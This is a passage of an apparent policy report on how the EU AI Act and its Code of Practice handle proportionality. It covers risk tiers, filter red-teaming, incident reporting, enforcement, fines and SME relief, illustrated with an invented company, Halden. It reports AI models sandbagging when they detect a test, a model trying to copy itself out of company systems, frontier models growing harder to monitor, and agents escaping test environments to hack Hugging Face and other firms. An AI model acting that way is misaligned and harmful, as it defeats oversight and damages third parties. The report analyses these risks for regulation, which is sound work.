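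A weak test can make a model look safer than it is, so Halden's testers must try to draw out as much capability as a real attacker in the scenario could, by giving the model tools, more computing time or extra training. They must also reduce the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by doing badly on purpose because it has detected the test. The chapter suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

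Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless Halden searches early and cannot find anyone qualified. In that case, Halden must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Finally, Halden estimates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate may be a probability distribution, a single word such as "moderate", or a cell in a table that combines "unlikely" with "high impact". This flexibility is sensible, because nobody has enough data to put a precise probability on the risk that a chatbot helps someone start an epidemic. However, the AI Office cannot easily compare one company's "moderate" with another's.

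### Risk tiers, the safety margin and the decision

Halden decides whether a risk is acceptable by comparing its results with the tiers in its Framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. Halden has written three tiers for cyber offence.

| Halden's tier | What the model can do | Test result that marks the tier | Condition for release |
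|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exploit known flaws in outdated software | 50% of 60 exercises | The model refuses harmful requests, and staff monitor for misuse |
| 2 | Break into an ordinary company's network without human help | 50% of 40 simulated networks | Experts get past the filters in at most 1% of attempts |
| 3 | Break into a well-defended power grid | 20% of 10 simulated grids | No release |

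Halden 2 breaks into 15 of the 40 simulated company networks, or 37.5%. This is below the 50% that marks tier 2, but the chapter also requires Halden to apply a safety margin. The margin must account for three kinds of uncertainty: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have missed something, and users may find ways around the safeguards.

Suppose outside testers once got a result 10 percentage points higher than Halden's staff with the same model, and better software tools are likely to add 5 more points within months. Halden therefore sets a 15-point margin and treats tier 2 as reached at 35%. Halden 2 is above 35%, so it needs tier 2 safeguards.

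Halden installs filters that screen requests and answers, and hires experts to try to defeat the filters. The experts succeed in 60 of 1,000 attempts, or 6%, against a limit of 1%. The risk is therefore not acceptable, and under Measure 4.2 Halden may not proceed with development, internal use or release until it has made the risk acceptable. If the model were already on sale, Halden might have to restrict access or withdraw it.

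Halden improves the filters and offers the model's full hacking abilities only to security firms it has vetted. It then has to identify, analyse and judge the risks again. This time the experts get past the filters in 2 of 1,000 attempts, and Halden judges the risk acceptable. The release moves from September to October.

### Providers set their own limits

Halden chose nearly all of these numbers itself. It could have placed tier 2 at 70% instead of 50%, or picked a margin of 5 points. With either choice, Halden 2 would have stayed in tier 1 and gone on sale in September without the filters. Another signatory could put an identical model in a different tier, and the two companies would then be applying different standards of "acceptable" risk.

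Halden must justify its criteria to the AI Office and cannot keep them vague. CSET also points out that companies set the criteria in advance, so they cannot simply adjust their tolerance when a release is due. This is an improvement on 2025, when almost no developer had defined an acceptable level of risk, according to assessments that CSET cites. But this check is limited because companies may update their Frameworks. Halden could raise the tier 2 mark in August, for example. It would have to send the AI Office the new version with a note explaining the change, but nothing in the chapter automatically blocks the change.

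Letting providers choose the tests makes sense. Which test best measures hacking skill, for example, is a technical question, and companies know their models best. Any exercise that legislators wrote into the Code would also soon be too easy. Letting providers decide how much danger is acceptable is harder to justify, because how large a chance of a mass-casualty attack the public should have to live with is a political question, and a company with a finished product to sell is badly placed to answer it.

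Critics have proposed two kinds of remedy. Martino Lena wants a public taxonomy of the choices that providers make about safety, which would make these choices visible without dictating them. A group of civil-society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers goes further in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Verification would catch a company that misreported its 37.5%, but the AI Office would have to judge the limits themselves to catch one that reported the figure honestly and set its limit too high.

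### Safeguards against theft

Filters do not help if someone steals the model and removes them. Halden must therefore name the attackers that its security should withstand. These must include at least insiders and outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Insiders include AI models as well as staff, so Halden must guard against a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. The explicit minimum does not cover state-backed hackers, but a company that expects them to attack must include them.

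The chapter lists measures such as encryption, background checks, a register of every device that stores the model, and isolated environments for running it. Halden may replace a measure with another that achieves the same aim.

### The Model Report

Before release, Halden writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that conclusion would no longer hold. It also gives the evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that officials can form their own impression. Halden must compare the risks with and without safeguards, attach outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows, and describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

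Halden does not need the AI Office's permission to release the model. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if Halden sends a short interim version and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The AI Office may therefore first read about a risk when the public can already use the model. Early cooperation, which the AI Office encourages, can reduce this problem, but the chapter does not give the AI Office time to study the full report before release.

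Halden has to revise the report if something seriously undermines its reasoning, such as a near miss or a new tool that makes the model more capable. Even without such an event, it generally has to send an update every six months for its most capable models. Companies have to publish only summaries of their Frameworks and reports, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises the chapter for limiting outside scrutiny.

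### Incident deadlines

If Halden 2 directly or indirectly contributes to a serious incident, Halden must send the AI Office a first report within a fixed number of days. The period starts when the company first knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
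| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

If an engineer at Halden finds on 3 November that someone has probably copied the model, the first report is due by 8 November. It covers what is known about the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. Halden then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident.

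The deadline for reporting a stolen model is shorter than the one for reporting a death, even though a death is more severe. This is probably because a thief can pass on copies or start using the model while the company is still investigating, so a delay of a few days matters more.

These duties cover a model's whole life, including testing before release. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. It wants to know how many there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments and security in response. The best-known case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

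### Where the Code adjusts the effort to the risk

Recital 26, the Act's main statement of its risk-based approach, leaves out general-purpose models. Article 56 partly fills this gap by requiring that the codes' measures for managing systemic risk be "proportionate to the risks" and consider both severity and probability. The chapter repeats this in its own recitals, which tie the degree of scrutiny, especially the detail of documents and reports, to the size of the risk at each stage of a model's life.

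Another recital invokes the precautionary principle for systemic risks that science cannot yet fully assess. Providers should therefore consider how the technology is likely to develop as well as what their models do today. As elsewhere in EU law, precaution can conflict with proportionality when evidence is limited.

The chapter mostly resolves this by putting the burden of proof on the provider, which will often have to use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. Halden may do less once it has evidence that the danger is small, but not merely because evidence is lacking.

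The clearest example is the lighter treatment of models that resemble one already judged safe. In November, Halden releases Halden 2 Mini, a smaller and cheaper version. Halden 2 has been through the full assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report, so it can serve as a "safe reference model". Mini counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- Halden foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about
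- Mini scores no higher than Halden 2 on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences
- nothing else about Mini gives reason to expect a materially greater risk

Halden has to check this separately for each risk. If Mini scores lower than Halden 2 on hacking and biology, Halden can skip the independent evaluators for those risks. If Mini is more persuasive than Halden 2, perhaps because Halden trained it for customer service, Mini still needs outside testing for harmful manipulation. If Halden 2 later loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another reference or do all the work it skipped.

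This rule avoids a lot of duplicate work where little new danger is likely. Its weakness is that a model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can also serve as a reference, even if it never went through the full process. Halden must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, which is a lower standard than showing that they are acceptable. The rule also favours established companies, since they have full information about their own older models. A newcomer would usually have to find a suitable model whose parameters are public.

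The security rules have a similar exception. A model needs none of the chapter's protection against theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it. The exception is therefore proportionate to the risk and applies whatever the company's size or wealth. Other parts of the chapter do take companies' resources into account, for example by letting small and medium-sized companies write less detailed reports.

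The glossary defines "appropriate", a word used throughout the chapter, as "suitable and necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Suitability and necessity are the first two steps of the EU proportionality test. The definition omits the third, which weighs the burden against the benefit. A provider that finds a necessary safeguard too expensive would therefore have to rely on the general recital on proportionality, which refers to the size of the risk, not to cost.

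### How the drafts changed, and the dispute over fundamental rights

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Under Article 56, it should have been ready by 2 May 2025, but it came out on 10 July.

The first draft, of November 2024, listed six types of systemic risk. Four roughly match today's specified risks, and the other two were large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The third draft, of March 2025, moved discrimination from the main list to a set of additional risks for providers to consider. The final chapter deals with automated research mainly under loss of control, which includes models that create or improve other models on their own.

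Civil-society groups objected that this sidelined fundamental rights. They had a strong textual argument, since Article 3(65) names fundamental rights in the definition of systemic risk and Recital 110 mentions harmful bias and discrimination. A company under pressure to release a model will also tend to focus on the risks it must assess and do little about the rest.

Measure 2.1 of the final chapter requires providers to identify other systemic risks besides the four specified ones. They first compile a list based on five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. They then consider what could cause each risk, and the chapter lists discriminatory bias as a possible source. If a provider concludes that one of these risks is systemic, it must write scenarios, run evaluations, set criteria and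 reduce the risk to an acceptable level, much as it would for cyberattacks. Providers must also report serious breaches of fundamental-rights law, even if they had not listed such a risk.

Companies must therefore look for these risks, but they don't have to conclude that there are any. If Halden 2 were only as biased against older job applicants as earlier models, Halden could argue that the risk is not "specific" to the most advanced models, leave it off the final list, and have no duty under the chapter to reduce it. Halden could not leave biological weapons off the list, even if it had better evidence that the model was harmless. For risks outside the four, the chapter also lets companies use other criteria if measurable tiers are unsuitable.

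The critics are right that the chapter protects fundamental rights less firmly than it guards against weapons or cyberattacks. Part of the cause is the Act's definition of systemic risk. Even if discrimination were still on the main list, that definition would let Halden make the same argument if it had not signed the Code. Restoring discrimination to the list would still matter for signatories, who would have to measure it and justify the level they consider acceptable. Now, Halden only has to describe in its Model Report how it identified its risks, and the AI Office can challenge the omission of discrimination if it notices it.

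## How much testing and enforcement is proportionate

Halden, the invented company from the previous section, chose its own hacking tests, and the AI Office has to judge whether they were good enough. It could ask for a more thorough test, which might cost the company hundreds of thousands of euros and delay a release by weeks. The principle of proportionality binds the AI Office as well as legislators, so officials must be able to justify every test they demand and every penalty they impose.

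In a February 2026 article in *Science*, Mougan and colleagues apply the three steps of the EU proportionality test to individual evaluations of AI models. Nine of the 22 authors work at the AI Office, which held the workshops that led to the article, so the article is probably the best public guide to how the office's staff approach proportionality.

### When a test is worth its burden

An evaluation is suitable if it tells the regulator enough about a risk to be worth running at all. Mougan and colleagues give four criteria:

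- It is realistic if it resembles actual conditions. A hacking test should include messy data, incomplete information and people who make mistakes.
- It is sensitive if the score changes when the model improves. A test that every model passes, or that every model fails, reveals little.
- It is specific if it measures abilities that matter for the risk in question, such as one step of a real attack.
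- It is rigorous if it follows measurement science, so that it measures what it is supposed to and gives reliable results.

Tests meet these criteria to different degrees, so the regulator has to decide in each case how much is enough.

An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome test would be at least as informative. The burden on the provider includes the cost of developing the test and the computing power, time and staff needed to run it. It also includes intrusion, such as when evaluators need access to sensitive parts of the model or have to interrupt the service.

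An evaluation is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh what it reveals. This depends on how dangerous the model appears so far, how sure the regulator is of that estimate, how large the provider is, and whether the provider caused its own difficulties. A provider that left one week for testing before an announced launch presumably could not complain that a three-week test was excessive.

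Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of burden against effectiveness. Each testing method is a curve, because evaluators can run it more or less thoroughly by changing the number of tasks or the tools they give the model. Each point on a curve is one evaluation. The necessary evaluations lie along the outer edge of all the curves, the Pareto frontier, where the regulator cannot get more information without imposing more burden. Suitability rules out the points that provide too little information, and balancing means choosing one of the points that remain.

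Suppose information is scored from 0 to 100 and a suitable test needs at least 30. The figures in this table are invented.

| Evaluation | Burden | Information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice quiz about hacking | €2,000 | 15 | Unsuitable |
| Easy exercises, 50 runs | €10,000 | 35 | Suitable and necessary |
| Easy exercises, 1,000 runs | €60,000 | 45 | Unnecessary, because the realistic tasks cost less and reveal more |
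| Realistic tasks, 40 runs | €50,000 | 60 | Suitable and necessary |
| Large collection of real security flaws | €300,000 | 80 | Suitable and necessary |

Three tests with very different prices all count as "necessary", because this step only removes tests that cost more without providing more information. The AI Office would still have to decide whether 20 more points of information are worth another €250,000. The extra information is probably not worth that much for a model that failed every easy exercise, but it may well be for one that solved most of the realistic tasks and is about to reach millions of users.

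### Three tests of hacking ability

Mougan and colleagues' case study is an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing methods, all of which let a model work on hacking tasks step by step in a controlled environment.

HonestCyberEval shows the model the sections of code where researchers have deliberately planted flaws, which is help that real attackers would not get. The test is cheap and easy to set up. A model that fails it is unlikely to manage a real attack, but passing is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

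BountyBench is closer to how security experts work. Its tasks cover more of the attack process, so it can distinguish between models that would all score near zero or near full marks on a narrower test. It can also show where a model goes wrong. But evaluators have to set up and coordinate several systems and pay for more computing.

Of the three, CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws, and it tests the whole process from finding a flaw to exploiting it. Luck affects the result less when there are more tasks of the same kind. CyberGym also appears to be the most expensive.

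For each of the three methods, neither of the others provides as much information at a lower burden, so all three are on the Pareto frontier. A regulator might therefore ask for HonestCyberEval first, and move to BountyBench or even CyberGym if the model does well or shows other signs of danger. Mougan and colleagues think this approach also reconciles proportionality with the precautionary principle, because testing continues until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

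Starting with the easy test works only if a model that fails it really can't do the task. A model that recognises the test and does badly on purpose would avoid the harder ones. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, failing a screening test is weaker evidence of inability than it used to be, and the AI Office has more reason to demand a second test even when a model fails the first. If a model's predecessor already passed HonestCyberEval, it would make sense to skip the easy test.

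### What the method leaves open

Nobody can yet fill in the information column of the table above for real tests. One evaluation may reveal more about a model's ability to find flaws and another more about its ability to exploit them, and there is no agreed way to combine the results. Results also vary with the number of samples and the details of the procedure. Mougan and colleagues want researchers to develop a set of measures that covers the different kinds of information. Where evidence is lacking, they accept that the regulator must make a value judgment.

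Burden has no common unit either, so it is unclear how much spending on computing would be as burdensome as letting an outsider inspect a company's most valuable code. Mougan and colleagues list three research problems: how much information a suitable test must provide, when two tests are equally effective, and how to make tests cheaper or less intrusive without losing information. They ask researchers who design evaluations to document how burdensome and how effective they are.

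Until then, the necessity step will settle few disputes. A provider can nearly always argue that its cheaper test is as informative as the one the AI Office wants, and the AI Office can nearly always dispute this. EU judges would probably defer to the AI Office. The method is still useful because it requires officials to explain what a more expensive test would add.

Mougan and colleagues also leave out the harm a test can do to outsiders, counting only the burden on the provider and its users. This risk became obvious in 2026. Anthropic's models hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, according to a report carried by Euronext. A realistic hacking test gives a capable model real tools, which make an escape more dangerous. Regulators who demand more realistic tests should therefore also demand more secure test environments, and count the expense as part of the burden.

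### The enforcement steps

The Act gives the Commission four main enforcement steps against providers of general-purpose models, from mild to severe:

1. Under Article 91, it can request documents and other information.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this if the information it has is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk.
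3. Under Article 93, the Commission can request corrective measures, such as better safeguards.
4. Under the same article, it can restrict a model's availability, or have the provider withdraw or recall it.

Fines can come at any stage. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that refusing an information request is enough for a fine. Providers can also be fined for denying evaluators access to a model or ignoring a corrective measure. Before taking most of these steps, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider then offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

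The AI Act partly fixes the order of enforcement steps. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern; answers to an information request are not enough. Article 93 sets no such condition for a withdrawal, but the Commission would find it hard to defend one as proportionate if it had never tested the model. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying in September 2026 that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary".

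### How high the fines can go

The highest fines in the Act are for prohibited practices, such as using AI to infer employees' emotions. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that member states set the penalties for these practices within the Act's limits. The Commission fines model providers. In both cases the ceiling is a percentage of worldwide annual turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher. Small firms have lower ceilings.

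| Breach | Ceiling | Company with €20 billion turnover | Company with €400 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 7% or €35 million | €1.4 billion | €35 million |
| Duties of model providers | 3% or €15 million | €600 million | €15 million |

These ceilings do not rise with the worst harm that a breach could cause. An employer that illegally uses AI to infer its staff's emotions faces a higher percentage than a company that skips safety tests on a model that might help someone start an epidemic. This is probably because legislators wanted to stop the prohibited practices entirely, whereas a model provider's breach may be only a missing document. But the same 3% ceiling applies to the missing document and the skipped tests, so the Commission has to distinguish between them when it sets the fine, by considering the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

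For a large provider, withdrawal of a model from the EU market may be a greater threat than a fine. A company that earns 20% of its turnover from selling one model in the EU would lose sales worth nearly seven times the maximum fine if it couldn't sell the model there for a year.

### The first information requests

The Commission first sought voluntary cooperation. In May 2026, according to the US radio station KFGO, Regnier said that OpenAI had offered access and that talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed its three cases at the end of the month. Both companies had told the Commission before they told the public. One official said at the time that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

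The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Only providers of systemic-risk models received the extra Article 55 questions that Mätzler describes, so the Commission put a modest burden on many companies and a heavier one on the few with the most capable models.

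Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests also covered outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies further requests in October. The scientific panel, whose members the Commission appointed in June, contributed some of the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

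The panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the experts warned at the meeting that leading laboratories were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and worried that many incidents might go unreported.

The Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing their replies. It has not found either company in breach of the Act.

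### Models that are not on the market

The companies may have a good defence, because the incidents happened while the models were being tested. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the incidents as a test of whether the Act covers such models at all. Bertuzzi's *Applicability of EU’s AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* reported in April 2025 that companies and lawyers were already asking how the Act applies during development.

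The obstacle is Article 2(8), which excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. An anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The attack on Hugging Face also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

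The virus comparison is a good argument for holding someone responsible, but it fits the text of the Act badly. Putting a model on the market means supplying it to others for distribution or use in the course of business, and nobody supplied the agent to Hugging Face. The Act also covers testing in real-world conditions, but it defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an unplanned escape is hard to describe that way.

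*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the Act covers most models that companies already use internally. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour. The argument has three steps. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. A general-purpose model usually has to be part of a system, with tools and permissions, to be useful inside a company. Under Recital 97, a model counts as being on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service.

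If Halden had an unreleased model, Pistillo's reading would give roughly these results.

| What Halden does with the model | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Tests it before anyone uses it for work | No, because of Article 2(8) |
| Gives it to engineers in Paris as a coding assistant | Yes, because Halden has put a system into service in the EU |
| Uses it in California and sends the results to staff in Paris | Probably, because the staff use its output in the EU |
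| Uses it only in California, and no output reaches the EU | Probably not |
| Builds and uses it solely for scientific research | No, because of Article 2(6) |

The last row raises the question of what counts as scientific research. Recital 25 distinguishes it from product-oriented research but defines neither. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which treats research as scientific if it happens under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be scientific, while using a model to make a company's chips run more efficiently would be product-oriented. Pistillo admits that the analogy is imperfect. Some purely scientific projects, such as CERN's particle accelerator, are enormous, and EU data protection law does not limit scientific research by scale. A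 discovery about how models learn can also end up being used in a product.

The weakest part of Pistillo's argument is its reliance on Recital 97. Article 2(1) applies the Act to systems that a company puts into service, but mentions general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. Article 3(63) excludes from its definition of a general-purpose model those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Pistillo rejects a generous reading of another recital on the ground that recitals cannot override articles, and a company could make the same objection to this use of Recital 97. The reply is that Recital 97 only explains what "placed on the market" means, which recitals may do. Pistillo also points out that, on the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover weak models in internal systems but not the strongest ones. On balance Pistillo's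 reading seems better, especially as systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties under Recital 97.

Pistillo's argument does not settle the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic, because even on this reading the Act does not cover testing before internal use. The argument applies if staff in the EU were already using the same models for their work, but only the companies know whether they were.

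A second possibility is that the escaped models were further-trained versions of models already on sale. The Commission treats such training as part of the same model's lifecycle, and Article 55 covers risks from development, so an escape could be evidence that the provider had neglected its duties. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter took a similar view, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

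This would be a stronger basis for a case than the comparison with a virus, but it creates a bad incentive. A company that released its model after an escape would have to answer for the risks of the model's development, but might not have to answer for anything under the Act if it cancelled the release because of the escape. Virkkunen nevertheless considers the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

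### How far the Commission should go now

As Uuk summarises it, the open letter of November 2026 calls on the Commission to follow its information requests with the full range of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The letter is from the civil-society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argue that the newest models have acquired dangerous hacking abilities and that AI systems out of their developers' control have already attacked European computer systems. They also expect enforcement to benefit European companies. That would be a poor reason to penalise an American company, but their argument about the danger does not depend on it.

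The companies favour a lighter approach. Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among those asking for industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. They have an obvious interest in this, but there are better arguments for moving gradually. The AI Office's evaluation unit is small, and a defeat in court over the testing exemption could weaken its authority for years. Companies that expect a penalty after every disclosure may also disclose less. The panel's worry about unreported incidents weakens this last argument, because it suggests that companies were withholding information even while the AI Office was cooperative.

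Fines for the summer's incidents would also be risky because the Commission's power to fine began only on 2 August. The duties already applied in July, but the companies could argue that a penalty would be retroactive. The Commission would have a safer case if it relied on later conduct, such as a misleading answer to an information request or a failure to fix the test environments.

Removing models from the market now would probably fail the first step of the proportionality test. The agents escaped from the companies' own test environments, and withdrawing a chatbot from customers would not make those environments more secure. Removal would make more sense if an evaluation showed that a model already on sale could do similar damage when customers use it.

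An evaluation is easier to justify. The AI Office first tried voluntary disclosure, found it insufficient, and then made formal requests. If the answers leave important questions open, it can reasonably say that less burdensome measures have not worked. An evaluation would also give it the grounds that Article 93 requires before it can demand better safeguards.

An ordinary benchmark would not be enough, however, because it measures a model's abilities and reveals little about how well a company contains the model. The AI Office is considering a more intrusive method called embedded evaluation, in which independent experts get employee-like access to a company's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on the method. Topics include whether access should be continuous or periodic, what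 evaluators may publish, and who resolves disputes about the scope of their work.

Such access would be a heavy burden, since the experts would see unreleased models and possibly training data. The burden seems justified for a company whose models have broken into other organisations' systems, at least until the company has shown that its test environments are secure. It would be excessive for most of the 30 or more companies that received the August requests.

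## Lighter duties for small firms and open-source models

The AI Office can adjust its demands to each company, but the Act also lightens some duties in advance for two groups. Small firms get relief because they have less money and fewer staff for compliance. Developers who publish their models free of charge get relief mainly because publication already gives outsiders much of the information the Act would otherwise require them to document.

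### Who counts as small

The Digital Omnibus added the EU's standard size definitions to the Act. An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A small mid-cap is larger than an SME but has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. If another company owns a quarter or more of the firm, some or all of the owner's staff and turnover usually count too, so a subsidiary of a large technology company is not an SME.

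A firm has to meet only one of the two financial limits. A laboratory with 40 staff could therefore raise €2 billion, spend it on chips, have almost no sales and still be an SME, as long as no large company owned too much of it.

### What small firms are spared

Most of the relief concerns AI systems, especially high-risk ones such as CV-screening tools. The Act gave SMEs some of this relief from the start, and the Future of Life Institute's text of the Omnibus shows which parts legislators extended to small mid-caps.

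| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Quality management scaled to the size of the firm | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified versions of some quality management elements | Yes, if the firm has no partner or linked companies | No |
| Priority access to national sandboxes | Yes | No |
| Priority access to an EU-level sandbox | Yes | Yes |
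| Lower ceiling on fines for prohibited practices | Yes | No |
| Lower ceiling on fines for other breaches involving AI systems | Yes | Yes |

Legislators extended the relief to small mid-caps because growing firms lost it as soon as they outgrew the SME definition. According to a recital in a Council of the European Union document, small mid-caps tend to grow faster and innovate more than SMEs but face similar challenges.

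The Commission's simplified form changes only how a firm documents its system. A 12-person company with a CV-screening tool can use this short form, and independent assessors must accept it. The company must still cover every topic on the Act's documentation list, check its data for bias and let recruiters override the scores.

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a firm develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Every member state must have one running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others. The AI Office may set one up for the whole EU, but mainly for systems whose provider also built the underlying model, so a typical small firm, which builds on someone else's model, will have to rely on the national sandboxes.

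### The fine ceiling that small model providers do not get

Article 99(6), in *Chapter XII* of the Act, caps fines for SMEs at the percentage of turnover or the fixed sum, whichever is lower. The Omnibus extended this lower cap to small mid-caps, except for fines over prohibited practices.

Providers of general-purpose models do not get this relief, however small they are. Their fines come under a separate article, and the European Commission's *Article 101*, which incorporates the Omnibus, keeps the usual "whichever is higher" rule for all of them.

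| Breach | SME, €10 million turnover | Small mid-cap, €100 million | Large company, €1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €700,000 | €35 million | €70 million |
| High-risk duties | €300,000 | €3 million | €30 million |
| Duties of model providers | €15 million | €15 million | €30 million |

The SME in the table could in theory be fined 150% of its annual turnover for breaching its duties as a model provider, while the large company could be fined only 3%. The Commission is unlikely to go that far, because it must consider proportionality when setting a fine and the Court of Justice can reduce the amount. But the ceiling is still highest relative to turnover for the firms least able to pay, which is the reverse of the relief for AI systems.

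One company can face both rules on fines. The Omnibus put the AI Office in charge of most systems that companies build on their own models, and fines for those systems follow Article 99. If the SME sold a chatbot based on its own model, it could be fined up to €300,000 for a fault in the chatbot and up to €15 million for a fault in the model.

Legislators may have assumed that only large companies build general-purpose models. Giving small providers the lower ceiling would make sense for ordinary models but not for systemic-risk models, because a fine of €300,000 would mean little to a laboratory with €2 billion in funding and €10 million in sales.

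### What compliance costs

Good figures on compliance costs by firm size do not seem to exist. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking conformity. This forecast predates the final requirements and does not separate small firms from large ones, but it shows how the same costs weigh more heavily on a firm with fewer customers. A firm with 10 customers would have to recover €900 to €1,450 from each, compared with €9 to €14.50 for a firm with 1,000.

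The most useful recent evidence is from Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*. They held 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants, drawn from companies of different sizes and from civil society. Their few figures concern technical standards:

- About 35 standards were in preparation, at a typical price of €100 to €300 each. Buying all of them would cost between €3,500 and €10,500, which is up to 1% of turnover for a firm with €1 million in sales and about 0.001% for one with €1 billion.
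- Companies estimated that complying with a single standard usually takes at least 12 months, even with outside help.

The interviews also show that the burden falls more heavily on smaller companies, which take people away from other work to comply, while large companies have legal departments. At Tiplu, a medical software company, a machine-learning developer had been helping to apply the Act for about a year and a half. Several interviewees added that customers prefer big suppliers because they assume those suppliers comply.

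Such a small, hand-picked sample cannot establish an average cost, and companies have reason to stress their burdens when a law is up for revision. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, so the interviewees were partly describing what they feared. But the burden almost certainly weighs more on small firms, because reading the law and learning a standard take roughly the same effort whatever a firm's sales.

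### Capacity and danger are different scales

Hacker, Kilian and Costas reject a general exemption for SMEs because people need a safeguard whether or not a firm can easily pay for it. Hiring tools and facial recognition, they argue, discriminate no less when their provider has fewer than 250 staff. They would keep the same standards for everyone and help small firms meet them with free advice sessions, document templates, shared testing tools and vouchers for conformity assessments. The German AI Association, an industry group, supported the study but had no obvious interest in this conclusion.

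A provider's size is some guide to danger when harm grows with the number of people affected. If two hiring tools each wrongly reject 1% of applicants, the one that handles 2,000 applications a year wrongs 20 people and the one that handles 2 million wrongs 20,000. A regulator with limited time should look at the second tool first. Lighter supervision of small providers therefore has some basis in risk. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because a single malicious user is enough to cause that harm.

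### A 40-person company with a frontier model

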